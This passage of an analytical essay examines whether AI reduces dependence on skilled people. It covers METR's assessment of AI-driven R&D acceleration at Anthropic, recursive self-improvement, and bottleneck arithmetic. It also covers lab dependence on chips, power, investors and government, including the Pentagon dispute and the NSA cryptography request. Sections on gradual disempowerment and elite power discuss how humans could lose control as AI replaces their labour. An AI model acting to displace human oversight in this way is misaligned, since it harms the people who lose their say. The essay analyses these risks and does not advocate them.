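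None of the outcomes in the table is dominance. More patents do not guarantee more profit, as EMI found with its scanner, and an industry can grow quickly while remaining small. Japan passed Britain as the largest exporter of cotton cloth in the 1930s, but that was more than twenty years after the period Juhász and colleagues studied, and low wages contributed a lot. The comparison of American with British and French patents comes closer to measuring dominance, because it shows one country's position relative to others. *Innovation Networks in the Industrial Revolution* (Rosenberger, Hanlon and Hallmann, 2026) does too, using patents from Britain and France to examine whether easier access to knowledge gave Britain its advantage. However, its method relies on a mathematical model of growth rather than on an accident that gave one country better access than the other.

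When the outcome being studied is dominance, inventors who move from one place to another also count, because attracting them is one way for a place to become dominant. An economist who wants to know whether a policy made a country richer has to subtract the inventors that one county took from another.

Better evidence could come from tracking market share and profit after a change in support that firms did not seek. For example, Switzerland extended patent protection to chemical processes in 1907, largely because Germany threatened it with tariffs. Since the pressure came from abroad, later changes in the position of Swiss dye firms would be better evidence of patent law's effects than changes after a reform the firms had asked for.

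Researchers could also study companies that lost their support after becoming dominant. From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish scientists, and many chemists moved to the United States. Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Fabian Waldinger found in 2014 that patents by American inventors rose by 31 per cent in the émigrés' fields. If German companies also lost more of the world market in those fields than in others, that would be good evidence that the dismissed scientists had helped them stay dominant.

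## Whether advanced AI still needs supporting institutions

Germany could not quickly replace the chemists it dismissed after 1933, because chemists take years to train. A company with a capable AI chemist could start another copy of it within minutes. Earlier general-purpose technologies needed people who understood them and firms willing to reorganise around them, which is why Ding gives so much weight to skill infrastructure. AI may itself supply some of the skill, research and administration. If it can supply most of them, the history of earlier technologies will be a poor guide to who gains from AI.

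### Research at Anthropic

AI companies are the best place to look for this kind of substitution, since they have the newest models and strong reasons to use them. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Its staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and headcount.

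METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, or roughly 0.7 of the 0.9 increase if the pace rose from 1 to 1.9. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train the models was not the cause.

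These figures are uncertain. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, and Anthropic's models already score near the maximum on many of the tests. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could help other developers, so outsiders can't check the 80 per cent figure and have to trust METR's judgement. That is easier because METR took no payment from Anthropic and says openly how it could be wrong.

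Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Claude did this work under human supervision, and Anthropic's own models judged who had led it. Those models may give Claude too much credit, but a constant bias can't easily explain such a large increase in six months.

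Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, extrapolated Anthropic's data and found that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining work is no harder to hand over than the first quarter was. There is some reason to doubt this. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers described "signs of life".

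### How a lead could compound

German dye firms funded more university chemistry, and the universities supplied them with more chemists, but each cycle took years. A company that uses its AI to improve its next AI could complete a similar cycle in months, without a university. In the extreme case, an AI system would design and build its own successor without people, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls recursive self-improvement. Anthropic does not think this has happened yet or that it is inevitable.

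Whether progress speeds up depends on two things. Better AI makes research faster, but each improvement is harder to find than the last, because researchers use up the easy ideas first. Suppose each doubling of an AI system's ability makes research *r* times as fast and makes the next doubling *d* times as much work. Then each doubling takes *d* ÷ *r* times as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months and *r* is 2:

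| | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work grows 1.5 times (*d* = 1.5) | 12 months | 9 | 6.8 | 5.1 |
| Work grows 3 times (*d* = 3) | 12 months | 18 | 27 | 40.5 |

In the first row, any number of doublings would fit into 48 months. No real company could keep that up, since experiments take time and chips are limited, but even a few such doublings would matter a great deal. In the second row, progress slows even though AI helps more and more. Nobody has good measurements of *r* and *d*, which is one reason well-informed forecasters disagree so much.

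The first row also shows that a competitor can fall further behind in ability while staying the same number of months behind. Suppose a second company follows the same path six months after the leader. When the leader completes its first doubling, the follower is halfway through its own. When the leader completes its seventh, after about 42 months, the follower has completed only four, and the gap in ability has grown from half a doubling to more than two.

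Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment of Anthropic, thinks this could happen soon. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she argues that a naive extrapolation of the acceleration leads to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, within a year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders are least able to judge this part of METR's report.

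A follower does not have to repeat all the leader's research if it can copy the results. Chinese developers such as Zhipu have caught up within months, perhaps with the help of distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. A lead is therefore more likely to compound if a company keeps its best models for its own use, so that competitors can't distill them, though the company would lose sales in the meantime.

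### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

The usual argument that AI will still need people starts from the parts of a job that it does not speed up. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest does not change, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

The work that AI does not speed up limits how much faster a whole project can become. Engineers call this Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If AI makes 80 days of a 100-day project 100 times faster, those 80 days shrink to 0.8, but the other 20 remain. The project then takes 20.8 days, which is about 4.8 times faster. Even if the 80 days shrank to nothing, the project would be only 5 times faster.

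As Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, human reviewers became the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

Most bottlenecks are less strict than this, because people can change how they work. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose colleagues disagree among themselves about his conclusions, tried to work out how much faster Anthropic's researchers had become. In the second quarter of 2026 the company's contributors added 8 times as much code a day as in 2021–24. Kwa assumes that coding once took half of a researcher's time. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, researchers could at most have doubled their output of both, even if code took no time at all. They would have had no reason to write 8 times as much code. Kwa therefore uses a standard formula from economics in which extra code always helps, but by less and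 less:

research output = (code)^0.5 × (other work)^0.5

With 8 times the code and no change in other work, research output rises by √8, or about 2.8 times.

A line of code today may be worth less than a line was in 2022. AI tends to write longer programs, and people ask it for things they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as the web pages METR staff have made to look at their own experiments. Kwa's rough central estimate is that AI code is 1.83 times as long as human code for the same purpose. On that estimate, the eightfold increase in lines of code becomes a 4.4-fold increase, and researchers are only about twice as fast. He settles on a speedup of 2.5 times as a reasonable guess.

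AI progress speeds up less than its researchers do, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. Estimates of how much faster researchers must become to double the overall pace differ widely. Kwa puts it at about 3.5 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a guess of 5. Cotra arrives at about 10, partly because she expects ideas to have become harder to find as progress sped up, and adds that Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12. If METR is right that the pace has doubled, mostly because of AI, either researchers have become several times faster since the spring or computing power was less of a bottleneck than most people thought.

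### More code but few more products

Software development outside the AI companies is evidence that advanced AI still needs supporting institutions. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads did not rise to match.

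Amdahl's law fits this result fairly well. Coding activity that rises by 180 per cent is 2.8 times as high as before. If coding were 36 per cent of the work of releasing software and nothing else became faster, releases would rise by a factor of

1 ÷ (0.64 + 0.36/2.8) ≈ 1.3

The rest of the work includes deciding what to build, testing it and persuading someone to use it. This is only a rough guide, because 180 per cent is the top of the range, and developers may also have put more changes into each release.

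The extra code may also be worth less. In a May 2026 survey, METR (2026) asked people separately how much faster AI made them and how much more value they produced. The two can differ because people take on extra tasks that AI does quickly but that were not worth doing before, so someone who finishes three times as many tasks may have added only small ones.

Developers' own impressions are a poor guide to how much AI speeds up their work. In METR's early-2025 trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had actually made them about 20 per cent slower. Later trials probably underestimate the speedup. In a February update, METR (2026) warned that the estimate from its later trial was likely to be too low, because the trial was missing tasks on which developers expected AI to help most, and probably the most active AI users.

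Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect the same gap between ability and results across society. They call AI a transformative general-purpose technology, but think that people and organisations will change more slowly than the models improve, and that this will determine how quickly AI affects society. They mainly argue against the belief, which they attribute to many heads of AI companies, that superintelligence will remove every such obstacle. Kapoor and Narayanan made an earlier version of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), where they compared AI to electricity and the internet.

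American factories took about forty years to gain much from electric motors, so AI's small results today are weak evidence about its results in 2040. The comparison is limited, though, because AI may be able to plan, test and manage the reorganisation needed to use it, which an electric motor could not do.

### When AI takes over the slow part

If AI also takes over some of the remaining work in the 100-day project, the speed-up grows very quickly:

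| What happens to the 20 slow days | Total time | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 20.8 days | 4.8 times |
| They become twice as fast | 10.8 days | 9.3 times |
| AI does all but one of them, 100 times faster | 2.0 days | 50 times |
| AI does all of them, 100 times faster | 1 day | 100 times |

Automating the first 80 days makes the project nearly 5 times faster. Automating the next 19 days makes it another 10 times faster. A company or a country could therefore see modest results for years and then very large ones, even if AI improved steadily throughout. The modest results so far are good evidence that people are still necessary, but not that they will remain so.

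How much a better model can speed up the slow part of a process depends largely on why that part is slow. Code review is slow because it takes a skilled person time and attention, and a better model could do it. A clinical trial is slow largely because patients have to take a drug for months or years before anyone can see whether it harms them. Neely reports in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy* (2026) that Kapoor and colleagues use trials as their example, and ask whether the trial process can be redesigned so that patients benefit sooner from drugs that AI helped to discover. AI could probably help to design shorter trials, but a regulator would still have to accept them.

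Law and political permission are the hardest supports for AI to replace. An AI system might write a better contract than any lawyer, but the contract is worth little unless a court will enforce it. Samuel Insull's engineers knew how to supply all of Chicago with electricity, but he still needed the city's consent. More intelligence might help a company win that consent, or a government might stop requiring it, but both are political changes. By contrast, a company can use AI to replace human skills without anyone's agreement. The need for chips, electricity and capital may grow as AI does more of the work.

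Substitution would therefore weaken some explanations of dominance more than others. Ding's would weaken most if a country with few engineers could rent as much engineering skill as it wanted. Teece's would still hold, because whoever owned the remaining scarce assets could charge more for them. The political explanations would also hold, and might matter more.

The companies could also become much smaller. The Decoder describes a scenario from Anthropic in which AI keeps becoming more efficient, people still choose its direction, and a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Such a company would need far fewer graduates, managers and training schemes, and at most 100 employees could go on strike.

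### Gradual disempowerment

The English Parliament gained power over William III because he needed its taxes to fight a war. Workers have power for a similar reason, since employers need their labour and governments tax their wages. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well only because they needed people to take part. If AI ends that need, people could lose control without any AI system trying to seize it:

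1. Firms that hand work and decisions to AI grow at the expense of firms that insist on close human supervision.
2. Wages, which have been about 60 per cent of American national income for over a century, become a smaller share. Households can then buy less, so businesses pay less attention to what they want.
3. Governments come to live on taxes from AI profits and have less reason to listen to citizens.
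4. AI companies use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more people.

In the milder version, people stay comfortable but have little say in how the economy develops. In the worse one, they can't afford land, energy or food, because AI-run businesses outbid them.

The third step would be a large change, because income and payroll taxes on individuals now supply more than four-fifths of American federal revenue. A government that raised most of its money from a few AI companies would depend on them as William depended on Parliament, and it would need its voters much less.

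Voters could act before this happened, for instance by taxing AI companies and sharing the money. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the companies would use all the influence their wealth buys to resist, and they admit that nobody has a concrete plan for stopping the process. Norway offers some hope, because it was already a democracy when it discovered large oil reserves in 1969 and has stayed one while the state earned huge sums from oil. But Norway still needed its workers, so its example doesn't show whether a democracy would last if it no longer needed them.

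Another objection, based on the bottleneck arithmetic, is that people could lose power less gradually than Kulveit and colleagues expect. While people do the last slow part of the work, they limit how fast the rest can go, and a firm may pay them very well. Their wages could stay high for a long time and then fall quickly once AI takes over that part too, which would give people less warning.

### Elites who no longer need the population

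Kulveit and colleagues worry that power will pass to AI systems, while the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho, in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), worries more about the people who control those systems. He argues that owners and rulers have always depended on the rest of the population to work, invent and fight, which gave them a reason to accept public education, welfare and the vote. With capable AI and robots, a country's wealth and military strength would no longer depend on the size of its population, and its elite could take those concessions back. The elite would also have no reason to support a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone that many people propose as an answer to unemployment. At the extreme, Carvalho thinks, the elite might see no reason for everyone else to exist.

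He calls this a tail risk, an unlikely but disastrous outcome, and describes two developments that could make it worse. Governments may exempt AI companies from ordinary rules to compete with other countries, so that a few firms absorb much of the economy and can punish a country by cutting off its AI. People may also stop learning difficult skills because AI is already better at them, and so become easier to replace.

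The powerful sometimes support other people for reasons besides dependence. Rich democracies spend a large part of their budgets on pensioners, most of whom no longer work. Pensioners can vote, and many younger voters have retired parents. Qatar, whose income comes largely from gas, provides its citizens with free health care and well-paid government jobs without needing much of their labour. But these citizens have little political power, and the migrants who make up most of the population receive far less. Qatar is therefore evidence against Carvalho's most extreme outcome but fits his fears about democracy quite well.

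"The elite" also consists of groups with different interests. Politicians want votes, and companies that sell to the public want customers with money. Carvalho's argument holds only if the groups at the top stop relying on the public at roughly the same time, or if the first to do so overpowers the others.

Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson took a milder view in *Power and Progress* (2023). They expected AI to lower many people's wages without causing mass unemployment, partly because they thought it was advancing too slowly to do more. Carvalho accepts that this is more likely but wants to examine what would happen if AI had larger effects. METR's findings make larger effects harder to dismiss than they were in 2023.

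Carvalho and Kulveit's group also disagree about economic growth. Carvalho thinks total output could shrink if AI and robots replace people, while Kulveit's group thinks it could keep rising even as less and less of it serves human needs. Kulveit's group may be right, since the owners of AI could keep buying chips, robots and power stations from one another, but neither account is based on a model that has been checked against data.

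### Landowners after industrialisation

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that owning shares will not keep people in charge if nobody needs their work. He compares future owners of capital with the landed aristocrats of the industrial revolution, who began with most of the wealth and political power but lost their dominance to people who understood the new industries better.

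The decline of Britain's landowners was slow. W. D. Rubinstein estimated in *Men of Property* (1981) that they made up more than half of the very richest Britons until about 1880, and the House of Lords kept its veto over most laws until 1911. Some families became richer than ever because they owned coal or central London land. On this evidence, Millidge's comparison supports a gradual loss of influence better than ruin.

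Landowners also lost power to other people, most of whom wanted to keep property law because they owned property too. AI systems might have no such interest. But systems that reliably did what their owners wanted would not compete with those owners, and the comparison with the landowners' rivals would then fit the new AI companies better than the AI. Millidge's argument is strongest where owners hand over decisions they no longer understand, as a landowner might have done with the agent who ran his mines.

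### Measuring dependence

Anthropic proposes that AI companies report how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee their AI agents, and how they divide their computing power among different purposes. The first of these bears most directly on substitution, but other measurements would show whether the change had spread beyond the laboratories:

| Measurement | Sign that dependence is shrinking | How it could mislead |
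|---|---|---|
| Share of AI research that AI leads | It keeps rising, and outside raters agree | AI may take the easy work first |
| Progress after skilled staff leave | The company hardly slows down | It may have lost the people it needed least |
| Software releases and sales, compared with code | They begin to rise as fast as the code does | Companies may release trivial products |
| Productivity in places with few engineers | It catches up with places that have many | Other policies may have helped |
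| Wages as a share of national income and tax revenue | Both fall for several years | Recessions and tax changes have the same effect |

Companies' own reports need outside checks. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company with access similar to that of its own risk staff. METR's experience shows why the terms of access matter. METR was due to check how Anthropic split its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped the check before METR had reached a conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

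The second measurement would probably be the most informative, because it tests what happens without the people instead of recording who did the work. A company could try it deliberately by giving two similar teams the same models and computing power but different numbers of researchers. If the smaller team made nearly as much progress, that would suggest the extra researchers were adding little. Wages and tax revenue are more relevant to Kulveit and Carvalho's fears, but they may be the last to change, because people can earn good money doing the remaining slow work until AI does that too.

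## Who depends on whom among AI labs, suppliers and governments

Even if an AI lab, a company that trains the most capable models, could do all its research without people, it would still need chips, electricity, money and legal permission. Whoever supplies these can make demands on it. Some people expect labs to become more powerful than any of their suppliers or regulators. Others expect suppliers to have the most power, or governments to take charge once AI matters enough to national security.

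### Resource dependence theory

Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik offered a general way to judge such relationships in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). Their approach, resource dependence theory, starts from the fact that no organisation produces everything it needs. An outsider's hold over it depends on three tests:

- How vital is the resource? Electricity may be a small part of an office's budget, but the office can't open without it.
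- Who controls it? This is not always the owner, because a regulator can decide who may use something it doesn't own.
- Is there an alternative? A data centre needs a lot of concrete, but so many firms sell concrete that none of them can dictate terms.

Two organisations can also depend on each other. If a lab buys 80 per cent of its chips from one company, but those chips are only 5 per cent of the company's sales, the chip company has more power. If they are 60 per cent of its sales, each could ruin the other. Tiziana Casciaro and Mikołaj Piskorski separated these two situations in a 2005 study of American mergers. Companies merged more often when their industries depended heavily on each other, and less often when one side was much more dependent, presumably because the stronger side had little reason to give up its advantage.

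Salancik tested part of the theory in 1979 by writing to American defence contractors to ask about their plans for employing women, which the government wanted them to have. Contractors that relied more on government sales tended to be more responsive. This is modest evidence, since answering a letter takes little effort, but it concerns the same kind of pressure that the American government has put on AI labs.

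### What a lab needs

Anthropic is the best-documented lab because it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026 and had to disclose its contracts. Most of the figures below come from that filing, as reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The electricity figure is the sum of two deals described by InterCapital, an investment firm.

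| Resource | How vital it is to Anthropic | Who controls it | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | It can't train or run models without them; total computing commitments are roughly $800 billion | Nvidia, Google and Amazon, and the factories that make their designs | Several designs, but very few factories |
| Cloud computing | At least $475 billion of future purchases | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and smaller firms | Other cloud companies, or its own data centres in time |
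| Electricity | Up to 8.5 gigawatts in two deals | Utilities, grid operators and local governments | Other regions, or generators on site |
| Investment | $141 billion raised, of which $131 billion is unspent | Large technology companies and other investors | Revenue, or a public sale of shares |
| Skilled staff | Claude still leads only a minority of its research | The staff, who can leave | Competitors' staff and, increasingly, AI |
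| Customers | $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026 | Mostly businesses, many free to leave at short notice | Other businesses |
| Legal permission | Anthropic feared that a full federal ban would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 | The federal government, subject to the courts | None inside the United States |

The government has the strongest hold over AI labs because legal permission has no substitute, although the courts limit how it can use this power. Labs depend next most on chips. Anthropic can choose among three main chip designs, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all the most advanced chips, so a blockade of Taiwan would cut off all three at once.

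Staff have more power over an AI lab than one would infer from its accounts. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days. Such a threat will be less effective if AI takes over more of the research.

### Suppliers that are also investors

Amazon and Google both own part of Anthropic and sell it computing power. In April 2026 Amazon promised to invest up to $25 billion, on top of an earlier $8 billion, and Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. Amazon could therefore receive about three dollars in sales for every dollar it invests. Google holds roughly 14 per cent of Anthropic, and its contract caps the stake at 15 per cent, according to Fortune (2026). Google committed up to $40 billion more in April.

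These stakes give the suppliers less control than ordinary shares would. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of shares, held mainly by "strategic business partners", that normally has no voting rights. The suppliers' influence comes from their contracts instead. OpenAI depends even more on one company. The newsletter capefearadvisors estimates in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that about 81 per cent of OpenAI's cost of revenue went to Microsoft, which is also an OpenAI investor.

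Anthropic has spread its business more widely and rents a data centre from a competitor, xAI, which develops the Grok models and is now part of SpaceX. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for the site in Memphis, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. The contract runs until May 2029. Anthropic gets computing power it badly needs, and xAI receives $15 billion a year that it can spend on competing models.

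Anthropic's customers can leave much more freely than Anthropic can leave its suppliers. In June 2026, it had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver and had committed to at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, much of which it owes whether or not anyone uses its models. If it paid the $475 billion evenly over ten years, it would owe $47.5 billion a year. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year. If customers cut their spending by a third, annual revenue would fall to about $45 billion, less than the cloud bill alone. The real payments will not be even, and revenue has been growing extremely fast, but a lab that stopped growing could soon depend on its suppliers' leniency.

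Anthropic has some room to cut its computing costs. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it to serve customers. In an emergency, Anthropic could do less research and keep its products running, but it would risk falling behind. It is encouraging large customers to sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments. According to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), it also plans to set up its own data centres. Pfeffer and Salancik would expect these responses, but even with its own data centres, Anthropic will still depend on chip makers and electricity companies.

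### Financing after the fall in AI shares

Shares in AI companies fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. The Next Web reported that the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite lost 5.5 per cent on November 5. Reuters attributed the fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' election victory would slow data centre construction. Chip makers' shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.

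A lower share price makes it more expensive for a company to raise money. Suppose a company worth $1,000 billion sells $50 billion of new shares. The buyers get 50 ÷ 1,050, or 4.8 per cent, of the company. If the company's value first falls to $750 billion, buyers get 50 ÷ 800, or 6.3 per cent, for the same $50 billion. The existing owners give up about a third more of the company for the same money.

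Anthropic could wait for share prices to recover because it had spent so little of the money it had raised. The fall is more dangerous for companies that have to borrow to build data centres before any customer pays. If they build less, computing power will later be scarcer for all labs, including those with plenty of cash. Anthropic's cash therefore protects it better from a bad year in the stock market than from a long shortage of data centres.

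### Electricity and equipment

The International Energy Agency projected in its November 2026 *World Energy Outlook* that the world's data centres would double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030. It found that slow grid connections and shortages of power equipment, computer memory and chip packaging were limiting growth. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland need far more power than the local grids can supply, and the agency does not expect all of them to go ahead.

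If the 8.5 gigawatts in Anthropic's two deals ran continuously, they would use about 74 terawatt-hours a year, roughly 15 per cent of the growth the agency projects for the whole world. Data centres rarely run at full power all year, and Anthropic may not use everything it has reserved, but other labs have plans on a similar scale.

An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* distinguishes between the computing capacity a company has contracted and the capacity that is "actually powered, permitted and online". If a data centre is late, Anthropic has to limit its customers' use, turn new customers away or buy computing power elsewhere at a higher price. The risk of such delays probably helps explain why it pays a competitor so much for the Memphis site, which already has 300 megawatts.

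Shortages also give power to small public bodies. A county board or state utility commission can delay a data centre worth billions of dollars, much as London's local authorities held up cheap electricity before the First World War. A lab can move its project to another state more easily than Londoners could move house, but other labs will soon be asking for spare power in every region that has it.

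### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US Defense Department had a great deal of power over Anthropic despite being a small customer. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The maximum, $100 million a year, would be about 0.3 per cent of Anthropic's annualized revenue in early 2026. The main source for the history of their dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

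In the autumn of 2025 the department told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal weapons that operate without human control. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons and that the law had not caught up with what AI surveillance could do. The department held that a private company should not have a veto over lawful military decisions.

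Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on February 24, 2026. He praised Claude but told them he had many other vendors, and gave them three days to accept his terms. If they refused, he would either declare Anthropic a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private companies, to make it provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats imply opposite views of how much the Pentagon needed Anthropic, since it would have no reason to compel the company to provide Claude if it could easily buy a substitute.

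Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth also barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. According to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), the government had never before designated an American company a supply chain risk. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it.

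The government's power over Anthropic therefore came mostly from its ability to frighten Anthropic's other customers. This fits Pfeffer and Salancik's second test well, because the government tried to control whom those customers could spend their own money with. Anthropic estimated that the full ban would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". A judge suspended the ban on March 26, so the estimate has never been fully tested, and Anthropic's revenue kept growing very fast.

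The government also found it hard to do without Anthropic. On March 4, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, one of his under secretaries wrote to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use Mythos, Anthropic's newest model. Hegseth may have been right that he had other vendors for most purposes, but he evidently did not have them for all.

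Two courts have since disagreed with each other. In August the California judge ruled that most of the government's actions were illegal, partly because they punished Anthropic for criticising it, but said the department could still choose another vendor. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a separate case under a different law, as Huamani reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work the department was entitled to. The California judge had stressed that Anthropic can't alter or switch off a model after delivering it. Both points can be true, because Anthropic still designs the next model. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*,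 expects the full appeals court to rehear the case.

### The request to pause cryptography research

The labs' dealings with the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, have been friendlier. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet and told the government, giving it time to prepare. The New York Times reported in early December that the NSA had asked both companies to stop this research and to limit any later work to a small team that coordinates with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*).

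*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the Trump administration asked AI labs for a pause. Officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work. It is still unclear what the companies did, but some may not have complied, according to the same report. The NSA has since disputed the reports (Barrett, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, 2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic announced no pause in the joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on December 5. They had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods and had consulted the government closely on what to disclose. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. This suggests they preferred to keep testing their models, though either company could have paused without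 saying so.

VandeHei also claims that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" without telling the public, and compares this to a secret regulatory regime. He names no source, so the claim deserves some caution. If he is right, the government already influences which models the public can use, and the labs have accepted this though no law requires them to. A lab that depends on the government for contracts, security clearances and protection from spies has good reasons to agree to an informal request.

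The government also depends on the labs. The companies found these weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and the NSA could not have had the same warning without access to similarly capable models. VandeHei calls the NSA the only federal agency with the technical skill and staff to test the best models thoroughly. If so, the government has few people who could tell whether a lab had left something out.

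### How often the US government has controlled major inventions

Past inventions give a rough idea of how likely it is that the American government will take control of AI. The researcher Bill Anderson-Samways compiled a list of important innovations since 1880. It covers general-purpose technologies, ambitious goals that scientists deliberately pursued, and technologies with both civilian and military uses. A later analyst adapted the list to estimate how often the government had been in control:

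| Innovations | Number | Under US government control | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27.5 | 7.7 | 28% |
| In war or cold war | 15.5 | 5.4 | 35% |
| In peacetime | 12 | 2.3 | 19% |
| Costing over $1 billion | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| Cheaper | 19.5 | 4.7 | 24% |

The government counts as in control if it could make at least half of the important decisions about development and use just before the technology first succeeded. Ordinary regulation doesn't count as control, but a joint project with private firms does if the government has at least half the say. When several organisations developed a technology together, the government gets a fraction of the credit. To compare costs across time, the analyst measured each project as a share of the economy in its day and applied that share to today's economy.

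The results depend heavily on which stage of an invention counts. The aeroplane scores zero because the Wright brothers worked without the government, although military orders later shaped the industry. The decoding of the human genome also scores zero, although the government started the Human Genome Project and paid for much of it. Counting both as government-controlled would raise the overall share from 28 to 35 per cent. Critics pointed out that if AI were scored like the aeroplane, it would already count as private, because the inventors of neural networks had little government involvement. The telegraph, which is too old for the list, would be just as hard to score, since Congress paid for the first line and private companies built the network.

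The sample is also very small. If one of the three expensive government projects had been private, the share for expensive projects would be 25 per cent, almost the same as for cheap ones. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval for 3 cases out of 8 runs from about 9 to 76 per cent. The comparison between war and peace mostly contrasts 1914–18 and 1939–91 with the years around them, but other things also changed between those periods, such as how much the government spent on research.

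Giving the expensive projects triple weight, because AI is also expensive, produces a base rate of 31 per cent for government control. That is a sensible starting point, but what is already known about AI should count for more. Private companies have built all the leading American models so far, which makes government control less likely than the base rate, while rivalry with China and the government's actions in 2026 make it more likely.

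### Who could end up in control

A partnership between the government and a few labs looks like the most likely outcome in the United States over the next few years, because each has something the other can't quickly replace. The labs have the models and most of the people who understand them, while the government has legal authority and the NSA. The government has also bought into the supply chain, taking a stake of about 10 per cent in the chip maker Intel in August 2025 for $8.9 billion, mostly by converting grants it had already promised. It did not take a seat on the board. Agreed rules for testing new models, or shared government computing centres, would strengthen the partnership. The public would still struggle to know who was making the decisions, especially if VandeHei is right that the government has secretly blocked some models.

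State control would become more likely in a war or serious crisis with China, or after a disaster caused by AI. It would also become more likely if the courts ultimately let the government punish a lab's other customers, since few companies could hold out against that. Cost is one obstacle. The Manhattan Project cost about 0.3 per cent of American output in 1943–45. The same share of three years' output today would be roughly $280 billion, well below what Anthropic alone has agreed to spend on cloud computing, though Anthropic's spending is spread over a longer period. The government could avoid much of the cost by taking over existing data centres, but it could not easily make researchers stay.

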